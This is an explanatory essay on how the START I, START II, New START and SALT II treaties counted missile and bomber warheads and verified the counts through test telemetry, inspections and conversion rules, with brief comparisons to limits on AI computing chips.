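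For the SS-18, the treaty's limits on missiles and warheads matched. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles, which at ten warheads each made 3,080 warheads. The treaty allowed 154 of them, which made 1,540, the warhead limit for heavy ICBMs. An SS-18 that carried a single warhead still counted as ten. Article V barred Moscow from lowering the number of warheads counted for each SS-18. Otherwise it might have proposed keeping all 308 missiles at five warheads each, which also makes 1,540. In a separate letter the Soviet delegation promised to eliminate at least 22 SS-18 silos a year, which over the seven years of reductions makes the required 154.

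### Numbers from a summit

The two governments agreed on the number for nearly every existing type in a joint statement at the Washington summit of December 1987. The Union of Concerned Scientists describes the numbers as generally based on the most warheads that a missile had carried in tests. The numbers for the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 match the tested maximums in SALT II. But START I counted three warheads on the Minuteman III, which the United States had tested with seven reentry vehicles, and ten on the Poseidon, which it had tested with fourteen. The Trident I's number rose from seven in SALT II to eight in START I.

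If the 1987 statement had copied the SALT II list and used START I's numbers only for missiles not on that list, the American missile force of September 1990 would have counted as 10,594 warheads instead of 8,210, and the Soviet force as 10,312 instead of 9,416. The agreed numbers lowered the American count by 2,384 warheads and the Soviet count by 896.

The negotiators most likely counted each missile type at the largest load it had carried in service, which was three warheads for the Minuteman III and nine or ten for the Poseidon. This is an inference, because the American commentary records only that the two sides agreed. If it is right, the numbers for these two missiles were close to their real loads but left out extra capacity that a test had already demonstrated. Five hundred Minuteman IIIs with seven warheads each would carry 2,000 more than START I counted.

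The 896 warheads on the Soviet side all came from the SS-N-18. The 1987 statement listed this submarine missile with seven warheads. In late 1990, Soviet officials said they had cut every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed all the platforms built to hold seven. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze confirmed this in a letter to US Secretary of State James Baker on 30 December. The data base therefore lists three, although the change used up part of a Soviet allowance for lowering attributed numbers.

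The Soviet Union had put three reentry vehicles on some of its SS-11 missiles, but could not aim them separately. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements*, the treaty made an explicit exception by counting every SS-11 as one warhead. This left at most 652 reentry vehicles uncounted, if all 326 missiles carried three. For a new missile type with reentry vehicles that could not be aimed separately, the treaty would have counted each one.

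### Missiles that did not exist yet

START I was to last fifteen years, and negotiators could not agree on a warhead number for missiles that nobody had designed yet, so the treaty included a formula for new types. The formula starts from the flight-test principle of SALT II, which used tests only to establish that a missile type had several warheads. START I also used tests to set the number. Each missile of a new type counts as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which any missile of that type has flown.

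As in SALT II, a release manoeuvre on a test flight counts even if the missile releases no reentry vehicle. The treaty adds the vehicles released to the release manoeuvres made without a vehicle, so a flight with four of the first and six of the second would count as ten. Manoeuvres for releasing decoys do not count, provided they differ from those for releasing a reentry vehicle.

A country might also test a large missile with few warheads and simply never practise the rest. To prevent this, START I set a floor based on what the missile could lift:

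minimum number = 40% of throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on that type, rounded down

Suppose a country builds a missile with a throw-weight of 1,050 kg and tests it with two reentry vehicles of 100 kg each. Forty per cent of 1,050 is 420, and 420 ÷ 100 is 4.2, so the missile counts as at least four warheads. A hundred such missiles add 400 to the total, compared with 200 under the flight-test rule alone. If the country had tested the missile with six vehicles, the formula would not change the count, because six is above the minimum of four.

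The figure of 40% was another compromise. On a modern missile, about half the throw-weight goes into reentry vehicles and the rest into the bus, its fuel and its guidance. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, some Soviet designs were less efficient than this, and Moscow insisted on 40% so that the formula would never count more warheads on a missile than it could carry. The floor is therefore a little low for an efficient missile. At 50%, the missile in the example would count as five warheads.

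The country can still influence the result through the weight of the reentry vehicle. If it tests the same missile only with 200 kg vehicles, the formula gives 2.1, and the floor falls to two. But the treaty forbids any increase in a type's number, and the commentary interprets this as banning flights of a new missile with lighter vehicles or a higher throw-weight if that would raise the number under the formula. A country that wants a low number therefore has to accept heavy warheads for the life of the treaty.

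The floor did not automatically apply to a missile whose whole payload had a fundamentally new design. The two sides would have to agree in the treaty's joint commission whether to use the 40% formula, and until they did, the missile would count as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with. This could have become a large loophole, so the treaty restricted which designs qualified. A new design could not have the essential features of any existing one or release reentry vehicles one after another towards different aim points. Satellites and radar had to be able to confirm that it was new, and each side could have only two such types.

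Another gap arose because the United States had agreed to sell Trident II missiles to Britain, which could test and deploy them with as many warheads as it liked. American negotiators told the Soviet delegation that British tests would not affect the number of warheads counted for the American Trident II. In July 1990 they added that any missile launched from American soil would count as American. The Soviet negotiator accepted this. A British submarine could therefore have publicly tested the missile with more than eight reentry vehicles without changing the American number.

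Since the formula depends on test flights, it cannot assign a number of warheads to a missile that has never flown. According to the commentary, if a silo was ready before its missile, the owner would have to declare the silo as holding an existing type and convert it later, because the treaty did not allow a launcher to be listed without a warhead number.

### Broadcasting the tests

A rule based on flight tests needs test records that the other side can trust. Article X of START I went further than SALT II's partial ban on encryption. It required the testing country to take measurements on board during every flight and broadcast them, and it banned encryption, jamming and narrow beams that only that country's receivers could pick up. After the flight, the country also had to hand over a tape of everything the missile had broadcast.

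Analysts can do little with a tape of raw numbers unless they know what the numbers measure. The owner had to supply the times of the commands that separated the stages and released the reentry vehicles, identify the channels with the acceleration data, and provide a profile of the missile's acceleration. The release commands show how many vehicles the missile released or simulated releasing, which is the number used in the flight-test rule. A given thrust accelerates a heavy missile less than a light one, so the acceleration data help analysts check the throw-weight used in the 40% formula.

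Each side could still conceal some measurements on up to eleven flights a year. The exception covered only the front section, where the warheads sit. To keep it from being used to hide other data, the treaty forbade reentry vehicles to transmit data about the stages or the release mechanism. At the last meeting of the delegations, on 29 July 1991, each government pledged to stop encrypting and jamming its test data starting 120 days after the signing, for a year or until the treaty took effect.

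### Checking a missile in its silo

Test data show what a type of missile can carry. To confirm that deployed missiles carried no more warheads than the number agreed for their type, each side could make ten reentry vehicle inspections a year, with no more than two at any one base. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, each side could also make fifteen inspections a year to check the data base and look for secret assembly of mobile missiles, and three at sites that had closed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* gives the same total of 28. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counts 70 sites in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan that American inspectors had to cover, so they could visit each site once every two and a half years on average.

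The inspectors gave little warning and named the base only after they had landed. From then on, the host could not move mobile launchers out of their areas or submarines away from the port. At the base, the team leader chose a missile in writing, and the host had up to eight hours to bring the team to the missile's silo.

The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Reentry Vehicle Inspections*, an annex to the treaty, sets out what happened next:

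1. The inspectors took up a position within 50 metres of the silo, from which they could see its upper edge and anything that came or went.
2. The host opened the silo door. From then on the inspectors watched that nobody removed a reentry vehicle, and they could look inside any vehicle or container involved.
3. The host took off the shroud, the cover over the front of the missile. It could do this out of the inspectors' sight, as long as they could be sure that no reentry vehicle left the area.
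4. The host could put covers over the reentry vehicles to hide their shape. The inspectors could examine the covers beforehand and measure the hard ones.
5. The inspectors looked at the front of the missile for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away, and counted.

If the host said that some object on the missile was not a reentry vehicle, it had to prove this to the inspectors' satisfaction.

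Inspectors checked whether a missile carried more reentry vehicles than the number agreed for its type. They did not have to establish the actual load, and the owner did not have to declare it. An SS-18 could pass with six warheads or with ten. This made inspections simpler and let the owner keep some secrets. An inspector at a data centre could similarly confirm that a hall held no more chips than its owner had declared, without learning what any of them had computed.

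Ten missiles a year is a small sample. If a country had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random inspections would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it had overloaded one in a hundred, the chance would have been about 10% in a year and 40% over five. One in a hundred of the Soviet missiles in 1990 was 23 missiles, and a few extra warheads on each would have added little to a total of thousands.

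Inspections mattered more for missile types that the treaty counted at fewer warheads than they had carried in tests. The Soviet Union had never tested the SS-18 with more than ten warheads, the number the treaty assigned it, so adding an eleventh would have required new test flights, which the treaty banned and telemetry would have revealed. The Minuteman III was counted at well below the number it had carried in a test, so the United States could have loaded more warheads without new flights. The Soviet side had to rely on the treaty's ban and on silo inspections to prevent this.

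### Why not fill every missile?

Under START I, 100 missiles that counted as eight warheads each added 800 to the total under the limit, whether they carried eight each or four. Unless the owner formally lowered the number assigned to the missiles, removing half the warheads did not reduce the total, and putting them back did not increase it. The rule therefore appears to have given each government a reason to load every missile up to its assigned number.

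The rule can be defended because the extra loading could not break the limit. Article V forbade either side to test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the number attributed to it, so that number was both the missile's count and its legal maximum. If a side's missiles counted as 4,900 warheads, they could not lawfully carry more than 4,900 reentry vehicles, apart from those on the SS-11s. The owner of the missiles in the example could go from 400 warheads to 800 without notice, but the treaty already counted 800, so the other side could plan for that number. This meets the needs of a rival that worries about breakout, but it does less for one that wants fewer warheads on alert, because START I gave credit for removing warheads only when the owner also lowered the attributed number, and only for up to 1,250 warheads at a time.

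There is little sign in American behaviour that START I encouraged full loads. According to a 2009 account by the Union of Concerned Scientists, most Minuteman III missiles carried one warhead and about 50 carried two, though each missile counted as three. Trident missiles carried four on average and counted as eight. But by then the United States had a separate reason to remove warheads, because it counted only loaded warheads under SORT, so these figures cannot show what it would have done under START I alone. Most of the removed warheads went into storage, since START I required the destruction of launchers but not of warheads.

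Counting unused capacity also affected which missiles were worth keeping. A government that wanted only two warheads on each missile could save room under the limit by replacing a type that counted as eight with a smaller one that counted as two. Because of the 40% floor, the new missile had to be too small to carry many more than two.

Unused capacity could also still be counted after the warheads had left the country. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited part of the missile force and became a party to START I. It sent all the nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, but in January 1997, according to the Arms Control Association, the treaty's rules still attributed 1,226 warheads to Ukraine, 874 on SS-19 and SS-24 missiles and the rest on bombers. The number would fall to zero only when Ukraine had destroyed the missiles and aircraft.

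## Bombers: weapons counted at a discount

START I usually counted more warheads on a missile than the missile carried, but it deliberately undercounted the weapons on bombers. A B-52 that could carry twenty nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a bomber with only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles counted as one, no matter how many it could carry.

A bomber has no fixed load to count. Warheads usually stay on a missile for years, but crews load a bomber's weapons before a flight and remove them afterward, and the same aircraft may carry nuclear cruise missiles on one mission and conventional bombs on the next. Negotiators could count the aircraft, the weapons it was equipped to carry, or the weapons in the bunkers at its base. The table shows what one bomber added to the totals in each of four treaties.

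| Treaty | B-52H with fittings for 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles | Bomber with only nuclear bombs and short-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | One place under the 2,250 ceiling and one under the 1,320 ceiling | One place under the 2,250 ceiling |
| START I (1991) | 10 warheads, or 20 if it was beyond the first 150 such bombers | 1 warhead |
| START II (1993, never in force) | 20 warheads | As many warheads as it had fittings for |
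| New START (2010) | 1 warhead | 1 warhead |

### SALT II and the mark on the wing

Under SALT II, a bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as one toward the ceiling of 1,320, the same as a MIRVed missile, and its cruise missiles did not count toward any total. The treaty limited only how many a bomber could carry, with a maximum of twenty on any existing type and an average of 28 across a side's cruise-missile bombers, which left room for a bigger aircraft later. At twenty each, the 120 bombers that fit in the gap between the ceilings of 1,200 and 1,320 would have carried 2,400 cruise missiles.

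Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft got no such allowance. Each counted as one place, so a bomber equipped to carry ten would have used ten places. The text of SALT II gives no reason for the difference, but a ballistic missile reaches its target far sooner than a cruise missile.

The type rule for silos also applied to aircraft. Once one B-52 could carry long-range cruise missiles, every B-52 counted as a cruise-missile bomber unless satellites could tell it apart. The general standard was a "functionally related observable difference", a visible feature that indicates whether an aircraft can do the job in question. If a country turns a bomber into a tanker and permanently seals the bomb bay, the change qualifies as long as satellites can see it, because the aircraft can no longer drop bombs. The treaty let each side help the other's satellites with cooperative measures. A white stripe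 on the tail would be easier to see but would not qualify, because the aircraft could still carry bombs.

The Soviet Union promised to add such differences to its 31 Myasishchev tankers, versions of a heavy bomber, within six months of the treaty's entry into force. It did not have to alter the Tupolev-142, an anti-submarine relative of the Tupolev-95 bomber, because the two governments agreed to treat it as a separate type.

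For heavy bombers of existing types, the standard was looser. A B-52 without cruise missiles escaped the 1,320 ceiling if it looked different from the outside, even if the difference had nothing to do with missiles. The US Air Force chose to mark the B-52s that did carry the missiles, fitting its converted B-52Gs with strakelets, small fairings where the front of the wing meets the fuselage. The strakelets also housed larger air inlets to cool the aircraft's systems, including those that supported the cruise missiles, according to *Opportunities to Reduce the Cost of Some B-52 Modifications* (1982), a letter to the Defense Secretary from the General Accounting Office, which audits government spending for Congress.

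The Air Force planned at the time to convert 105 B-52Gs and all 96 B-52Hs to carry cruise missiles, and to leave 67 B-52Gs without them. If those 67 had looked the same as the converted bombers, they would have counted too. A side with the maximum number of MIRVed missiles had room for only 120 such bombers. The 201 converted bombers already exceeded that number, so each of the 67 that counted would have reduced the number of MIRVed missiles the United States could keep by one.

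The Air Force also wanted strakelets on the B-52Hs, at a cost of $35 million, or about $365,000 per aircraft. GAO doubted that they were necessary. The B-52H has larger engines than other B-52s, which the Soviet side had recognised in the discussions before SALT II, and it did not need the extra cooling. Once the Air Force had converted all 96, every B-52H would be equipped with cruise missiles, so there would be no others to confuse them with. GAO suggested that a special marking might be enough, if the aircraft needed any mark at all.

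A mark of this kind shows which aircraft the owner has declared, but does not stop the owner from fitting missiles to an unmarked one. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, the B-52G carried twelve cruise missiles under its wings, and the B-52H carried eight more in its bomb bay. A satellite might spot missiles under an unmarked bomber's wings, but not missiles inside it. In SALT II, the parties accepted this risk for the aircraft of 1979 and set the stricter standard for later types.

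### START I: ten for an American bomber, eight for a Soviet one

START I limited warheads, so each bomber needed a number. Under Article III, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs counted as ten warheads, and each of the first 180 Soviet ones counted as eight. Another article capped the load at twenty ALCMs on an American bomber and sixteen on a Soviet one. The discount could therefore reach half:

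- United States: 150 bombers × 10 = 1,500 warheads counted, and 150 × 20 = 3,000 that they could carry.
- Soviet Union: 180 bombers × 8 = 1,440 warheads counted, and 180 × 16 = 2,880 that they could carry.

According to the official American commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, fewer warheads were counted for each Soviet bomber because Soviet bombers had fittings for fewer missiles. The commentary also gives similar totals for the warheads that might go uncounted, 1,500 on the American side and 1,440 on the Soviet side.

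The discount stopped after the first 150 or 180 bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of ALCMs that any bomber of the same type and variant had fittings for. The commentary calls this a compromise to ease Soviet worries about the undercount. A B-52G above the threshold counted as twelve. A B-52H counted as twenty even if it had fittings for only twelve, because some B-52Hs had fittings for twenty. The United States could avoid this by declaring two variants.

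Each country chose which of its bombers to list above the threshold, and this could change its warhead total. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives 1,968 warheads for American B-52s with ALCMs in September 1990. That total fits 189 bombers with 39 B-52Gs above the threshold (150 × 10 + 39 × 12). If the 39 had been B-52Hs, the total would have been 2,280 (150 × 10 + 39 × 20). The discount was ten warheads on a B-52H but only two on a B-52G, so it made sense to use the 150 discounted places for B-52Hs first. The Soviet Union had 99 bombers with ALCMs, far below its threshold of 180, so each counted as eight warheads.

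The larger discount applied to bombers without long-range air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs). The United States had 290 B-52s and 95 B-1s in this class in 1990, and together they counted as 385 warheads. A government had to show that an aircraft belonged in this class. If one bomber of a type had ALCMs, all the others of that type counted as having them, unless they lacked the equipment and were distinguishable from those that had it. A type counted as having none if nobody had ever flight-tested a long-range nuclear ALCM from it. The B-1 benefited from this rule, and the two delegations exchanged letters with detailed provisions to give confidence that it had not been equipped for ALCMs.

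START I had a similar rule for air-launched cruise missiles because nuclear and conventional ones can look alike. Any long-range type first flown from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 counted as nuclear. A later conventional type was exempt only if it was distinguishable from the nuclear ones.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *START II Treaty* (1995) reproduces Congressional Research Service estimates of the forces each country would have under START I. The United States would have 4,900 warheads on missiles, exactly the treaty's limit for missiles. This left 1,100 of the 6,000 warheads for bombers, and the Service expected those bombers to have 4,504 weapons, about four for each warhead counted. It expected Russian bombers to have 1,888. The actual totals would have been 9,404 for the United States and 6,784 for Russia, although both countries were at or below the limit of 6,000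 under the treaty's counting rules. Another table in the same report has 8,500 and 6,500, so the estimates are rough, but on either set the United States gained several times as much from the discount as Russia did.

Bombers got no discount under the limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers. Each counted as one, the same as a missile, so neither side could build an unlimited number of bombers.

### START II: as many as the fittings allow

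The *START II Treaty*, signed seventeen months after START I, would have ended the discount. Each bomber would have counted as the number of nuclear weapons for which any bomber of its type or variant was "actually equipped", including bombs and short-range missiles as well as cruise missiles. A memorandum listed the number for every type. Within 180 days of entry into force, each side would have shown the other side's inspectors one bomber of each type so that they could check the fittings. To change a number, the owner would have had to give 90 days' notice and show the altered aircraft.

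For the United States, this meant letting Russian inspectors look into the weapons bays of the B-2 stealth bomber, which START I had not allowed. American crews could cover parts of the aircraft to protect its secrets.

The number was still attributed, so a B-52H with fittings for twenty weapons would have counted as twenty even when it carried none. But counting in full would have changed which bombers were worth keeping. The Congressional Research Service expected American bomber weapons to fall from 4,504 under START I to 1,260 under START II. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported that the United States would eliminate 28 B-52Hs and give all its B-1Bs conventional roles, which would take the B-1Bs out of the count. Since the treaty never entered into force, nobody carried out the exhibitions or tested the rule in a dispute.

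### New START: one bomber, one warhead

Under SORT, the treaty between START II and New START, each government counted as it liked. According to Hans Kristensen, who studied nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, the United States counted bomber weapons that were on the aircraft or in storage at bomber bases. In the five years before 2010, the Air Force moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from the bases to central storage, which removed them from the total. This count was closer to the actual number of weapons than START I's, and the government responded to it by moving weapons.

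New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, but it counted each deployed heavy bomber equipped for nuclear arms as one warhead. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, which the US government prepared for the Senate, explains that neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. The method used for missiles would therefore have given every bomber a count of zero, even though bombers could deliver the weapons stored on or near their bases. The count of one was between zero and the number of weapons a bomber could carry, but much closer to zero.

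U.S. government data for 1 March 2019 list 49 deployed heavy bombers, 37 B-52Hs and 12 B-2As. They counted as 49 of the 1,365 warheads in the American total. The B-52Hs alone could have carried 740 weapons, at twenty each.

A B-52H converted to carry only conventional weapons did not count at all, so the treaty required that satellites or inspectors be able to distinguish it from a nuclear-capable one. *Nuclear-capable B-52H Stratofortress bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) is a visual guide to the 76 aircraft in the active fleet, meant to help governments and citizens of countries that host B-52s tell which ones are nuclear-capable. It relies on the same visible differences that a treaty inspector would use.

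### Slow, recallable and stored apart

The first argument for counting a bomber at less than its load is that it is slow. A ballistic missile can cross between continents in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. *New START* (Pifer, 2010), an article by a retired American diplomat, says START I discounted bombers because they are slower, can be recalled, and must get past air defences, which the treaty did not limit. American negotiators had sought preferential treatment for bombers for some forty years because they considered bombers the weapons least likely to make a crisis worse. A government that fears a surprise attack on its silos has little to fear from aircraft it can see coming for hours. The official analysis of the New START treaty also gives this reason.

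The START I numbers fit this argument in one respect. A bomber with gravity bombs, which has to fly through any defences around its target, counted as one warhead, while a bomber with ALCMs, which can launch from far outside those defences, counted as eight or ten.

The other argument concerns inspection. Counting the actual bomber weapons under New START would have meant counting them in storage bunkers. Kristensen and *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2010) both say that the United States wanted to do this and Russia refused. The Center suggests that Russia may not have wanted inspectors at its bomber bases, or may have wanted to keep treating stored weapons as not deployed, as it had under SORT. Russia may also have refused because, if bomber weapons had counted in full, the United States would have had to remove several hundred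 warheads elsewhere, most easily from submarine missiles, and could have put them back later.

Whether the rule undercounted depends on what "deployed" means. The Center points out that one weapon per bomber is too high if only loaded weapons count as deployed, since the bombers carried none, but far too low if weapons in bunkers beside the runway also count. It adds that the United States could still count the bombers by satellite and had learned from fifteen years of START I what Russian bombers could carry.

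### Meeting the limit without the cuts

Kristensen called the rule "fake" and estimated its effect in March 2010, just before the two presidents signed the treaty:

| | Estimated warheads deployed, including those at bomber bases | Total under New START's rule | Cut needed to reach 1,550 from the estimate | Cut needed under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 550 | 100 |
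| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 1,050 | 190 |

The rule left out about 1,310 warheads, which Kristensen estimated was more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had combined. The Russian base at Engels might hold hundreds of weapons, but its 36 bombers would count as only 36 warheads.

The White House had presented 1,550 as a 30% cut from SORT's upper limit of 2,200. Critics of the treaty objected to this figure, and their arithmetic was right. The New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* observed that a side already at SORT's lower limit of 1,700 would have to remove only 150 warheads, under 9%, and because of the bomber rule might not have to remove even those. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* called the claim of a 30% reduction false. It also complained that New START had dropped START I's ban on putting ICBMs on bombers, so that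 an aircraft loaded with them might count as one warhead. The United States had tested the idea decades earlier. Such a bomber's weapons would be as fast as other ballistic missiles but still counted at the bomber discount, which SALT II had prevented by counting each air-launched ballistic missile separately.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied that if the rule gave anyone an advantage, it was the United States, which had more nuclear bombers. Kristensen's estimates suggest that Russia benefited more when only the weapons actually at the bases are considered, with about 860 Russian warheads uncounted against 450 American ones. Both claims can be true because the United States had more aircraft to load but had already moved many of their weapons away to satisfy its own reading of SORT.

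The most damaging criticism is that the discount, which its defenders justified by the slowness of bombers, let a side keep more warheads on missiles, the fastest weapons. START I limited this by allowing no more than 4,900 of its 6,000 warheads on missiles, but New START had no such limit within its total of 1,550. In March 2019 the United States had 1,316 warheads on missiles. If its 49 bombers had counted as ten warheads each, they would have used 490 of the 1,550 and left 1,060 for missiles, so the United States would have had to take 256 warheads off its missiles.

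### A judgement about danger, or a way round a measurement

A treaty may discount a weapon because it is less dangerous than others, or only because the parties cannot agree on how to count it. A better way of counting would remove only the second reason, so the two kinds of discount call for different treatment.

START I's discount was mostly of the first kind. The negotiators knew how many missiles each type of bomber could carry, and the treaty used that number from the 151st American bomber onwards. They could have used it for every bomber, but they chose ten and eight because the United States wanted bombers to count for less and the Soviet Union would accept only a limited discount.

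New START's rule looks like the second kind, since nobody could count the weapons without entering the bunkers. But that does not explain why the number was one. Kristensen asked why the two sides had not chosen ten, as in START I, or twelve, roughly the middle of the range that American and Russian bombers could carry. Neither figure would have required inspections. Pifer calls the choice "somewhat arbitrary". The danger argument supports a number below twelve, but not specifically the number one.

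START II is hard to explain by the danger argument alone. The B-52 was as slow in 1993 as in 1991 and 2010, yet both governments agreed to count its weapons in full. The most likely reason is that Russia was giving up its MIRVed land-based missiles, and Boris Yeltsin had objected that George H. W. Bush's first proposal would leave the United States ahead in bombers and submarine warheads. The official explanations of START I and New START do not base the counts of ten, eight or one on any estimate of how much less dangerous a bomber's weapon is.

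A cap on computing power could include discounts of both kinds. Regulators might count chips that only answer customers' questions at half their rating because they consider training new models more dangerous, or because they cannot measure how busy the chips are. The first reason is weaker for chips than for bombers, because a bomber stays slow but a chip that serves customers can be switched to training. If 100,000 chips counted as 50,000 and the owner switched them all to training, they would have twice as much computing power for training as the total showed.

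SALT II's distinction between kinds of visible difference would help in classifying computing sites. An operator's declaration, or a sign on the building, would resemble the strakelets, because it would show what the owner had said about the site. Chips without the fast connections needed for large training runs would come closer to a functionally related difference, since the owner would have to rebuild the site before using it for such a run. Inspectors would have to check the connections from inside, because satellites cannot see them.

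## Removing warheads and converting systems so that they count for less

Under START I, a government could make its force count for less than the agreed numbers in two ways. It could remove warheads from its missiles and formally lower the number attributed to them, which arms controllers call downloading. It could also alter or destroy launchers or bombers so that they counted as something else or stopped counting.

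Removing warheads and converting systems both carry a risk of breakout, because warheads that come off a missile usually go into storage and a crew can put them back. START I had strict rules to limit this risk. Later treaties loosened them to save money, which led to a dispute that Washington and Moscow never settled.

### Taking warheads off a missile

Article III(5) of START I, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, let each side reduce the number of warheads counted for its existing missile types by up to 1,250 in total at any one time. The United States could do this for the Minuteman III and up to two other types, and the Soviet Union for the SS-N-18 submarine missile and up to two others. On each side, those other types could account for at most 500 of the 1,250, and no missile among them could be reduced by more than four warheads.

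START I also regulated the hardware. Reentry vehicles sit on a platform at the front of the missile. If a crew removes four vehicles from a platform built for seven, four empty places remain, and a crew with a crane can refill them. The treaty therefore required the owner to destroy the platform and fit a new one whenever more than two warheads were removed. For the Minuteman III, it required a new platform after the removal of even one warhead.

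Missiles of the same type that counted as different numbers of warheads could not share a base. Suppose a base had fifty Minuteman IIIs that counted as three warheads each and a hundred that counted as one. If an inspector found three reentry vehicles in a silo, the host could say the silo was one of the fifty. With one number for the whole base, any missile there with more warheads than that number is a violation. Because submarines move, the treaty applied the rule to them by ocean. The United States could have lowered the number for Trident missiles in the Pacific without changing it for those in the Atlantic.

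One clause discouraged removing warheads from missiles to make room for new weapons. If the Soviet Union had cut its SS-24 intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from ten warheads to six, no new Soviet ICBM could have counted as more than six warheads. New ICBMs also could not have carried more than six, because no missile could carry more warheads than it counted as.

The overall ceiling on removed warheads limited the danger if a side cheated or left the treaty. A side that put them all back would have added at most 1,250 warheads to a force capped at 6,000, or about a fifth.

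The Soviet Union used most of its allowance for removed warheads on the treaty's first day, because the four warheads it had already taken off each deployed SS-N-18 counted against that allowance. These came to 896, which left 354 for any other types. The total fell as SS-N-18s were retired. The Arms Control Association's figures for January 2000 list 624 warheads on the SS-N-18 force, at three per missile, so 208 missiles remained and the total had fallen to 832.

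The United States was slower. By January 2000 it had apparently not lowered the number of warheads counted on any type of missile, since its missile warhead totals all divide evenly by the original numbers of three, eight and ten. But it had already removed warheads. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) reports that the Pentagon planned to keep 336 Trident II missiles at their current loads, a total of 1,680 warheads, or five per missile, although START I counted eight.

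The Minuteman III came next. According to *"DeMIRVing" Minuteman III Missiles*, an online history, in 2001 the Air Force began taking two of the three warheads off each of the 150 missiles at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. START I allowed reductions on this missile only during the treaty's first seven years, which ended in December 2001. The removals met the rule about bases because every missile at Warren was treated alike. At the two other Minuteman bases, Malmstrom and Minot, commanders could choose between one and three warheads for each missile. Loads that varied within a base could not lower the START I count, so removals at these two bases probably had no effect on it, though they did count under SORT. A crew took the last extra warheads off a Minuteman III at Malmstrom in June 2014.

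START I did not allow a Trident II missile to count as fewer than four warheads, a limit that mattered most for people who wanted deep cuts. Bruce Blair, a former Air Force officer who campaigned for smaller arsenals, proposed in 2000 to put 480 warheads on ten Trident submarines with 24 missiles each, or two warheads per missile. A Defense Department official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the reason for the limit was uploading, the return of warheads to a missile with empty places. Blair's 240 missiles could have gone from 480 warheads to 1,920 without any new launchers.

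### What START II loosened

START II, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned ICBMs with more than one. Neither government wanted to scrap every missile that could carry several, so the treaty relaxed the rules on downloading, which means removing warheads from a missile so that it counts for fewer.

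| | START I | START II |
|---|---|---|
| Most warheads a side could remove in all | 1,250 | No limit |
| Most from types other than the Minuteman III and SS-N-18 | 500 | No limit |
| Most from one missile of those other types | 4 | 4, or 5 on up to 105 ICBMs of one type |
| New platform | After a cut of more than two, and after any cut to a Minuteman III | Not required |

The exception for 105 missiles fits the SS-19, which counted as six warheads and would have had to count as one to be exempt from the ban. The treaty confined these missiles to silos that had held the same type when the two presidents signed START I. It also forbade a side to raise a missile's warhead count after lowering it, but little except this legal rule would have prevented a side from doing so, because the old platforms would still have been in place.

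The American plan for START II kept 500 Minuteman IIIs with one warhead each and 336 Trident IIs with five. If the United States had later restored them to three and eight warheads, it would have added 1,000 warheads on land and 1,008 at sea, which together equal 57% of the treaty's 3,500-warhead limit. Russia could have added 525 warheads on 105 SS-19s and, if it had rebuilt the seven-warhead platforms, 832 on its remaining SS-N-18s. The combination of a lower limit and easier downloading left more room for breakout, relative to the legal force, than START I had. The treaty never entered into force, so neither side had to rely on these rules.

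### Concrete in the silo

Converting the launcher is a more drastic way to lower a count than removing warheads. START I generally required that a launcher converted for a different missile be unable to launch the old one. A converted silo counted as holding the new type once the owner installed a missile or training model of that type, or put the silo door back on. A submarine changed category only after the shipyard had converted every tube and sea trials had begun, so converting only some of the tubes did not lower its count.

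The timing rules for bombers suggest that the negotiators preferred overcounting to undercounting. A bomber refitted to carry long-range cruise missiles counted at the higher number as soon as it left the workshop. A bomber converted the other way kept its higher number until the other side's inspectors had looked at it or the 20 days allowed for an inspection had run out.

To remove a silo from the count altogether, the owner had to dig it out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. To remove a submarine's launch tubes from the count, a shipyard had to cut the missile section out of the hull. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report on New START describes this as essentially destroying the submarine.

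The most elaborate conversion was the one START II designed for SS-18 silos. Russia could keep up to 90 of them for single-warhead missiles if it did the following:

1. Russia would remove the missile and its canister and give at least 30 days' notice before pouring concrete.
2. Workers would pour concrete into the bottom of the silo to a height of five metres.
3. They would fix a steel ring no more than 2.9 metres wide near the top, attached so that nobody could take it out without destroying it. The SS-18 is about three metres wide.
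4. American inspectors could watch the whole pour, or measure the depth of the silo before and after, and could measure the ring.
5. The silo would then count as holding one warhead.

Russia also promised never to put a canister wider than 2.5 metres in such a silo. Inspectors would have had four extra visits a year to look at the missiles in these silos and check that the ring was still there. Russia would have had to destroy the SS-18 missiles, by cutting up the stages and crushing the front sections, or use them to launch objects into space.

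Ninety silos with ten warheads each would have counted as 900 warheads before conversion and 90 after it. To get the other 810 back, Russia would have had to remove the ring, dig out five metres of concrete and build new missiles, and satellites could have seen the work. Without START II, Russia did not have to convert the silos. In January 2000 it still had 180 SS-18s, which counted as 1,800 warheads.

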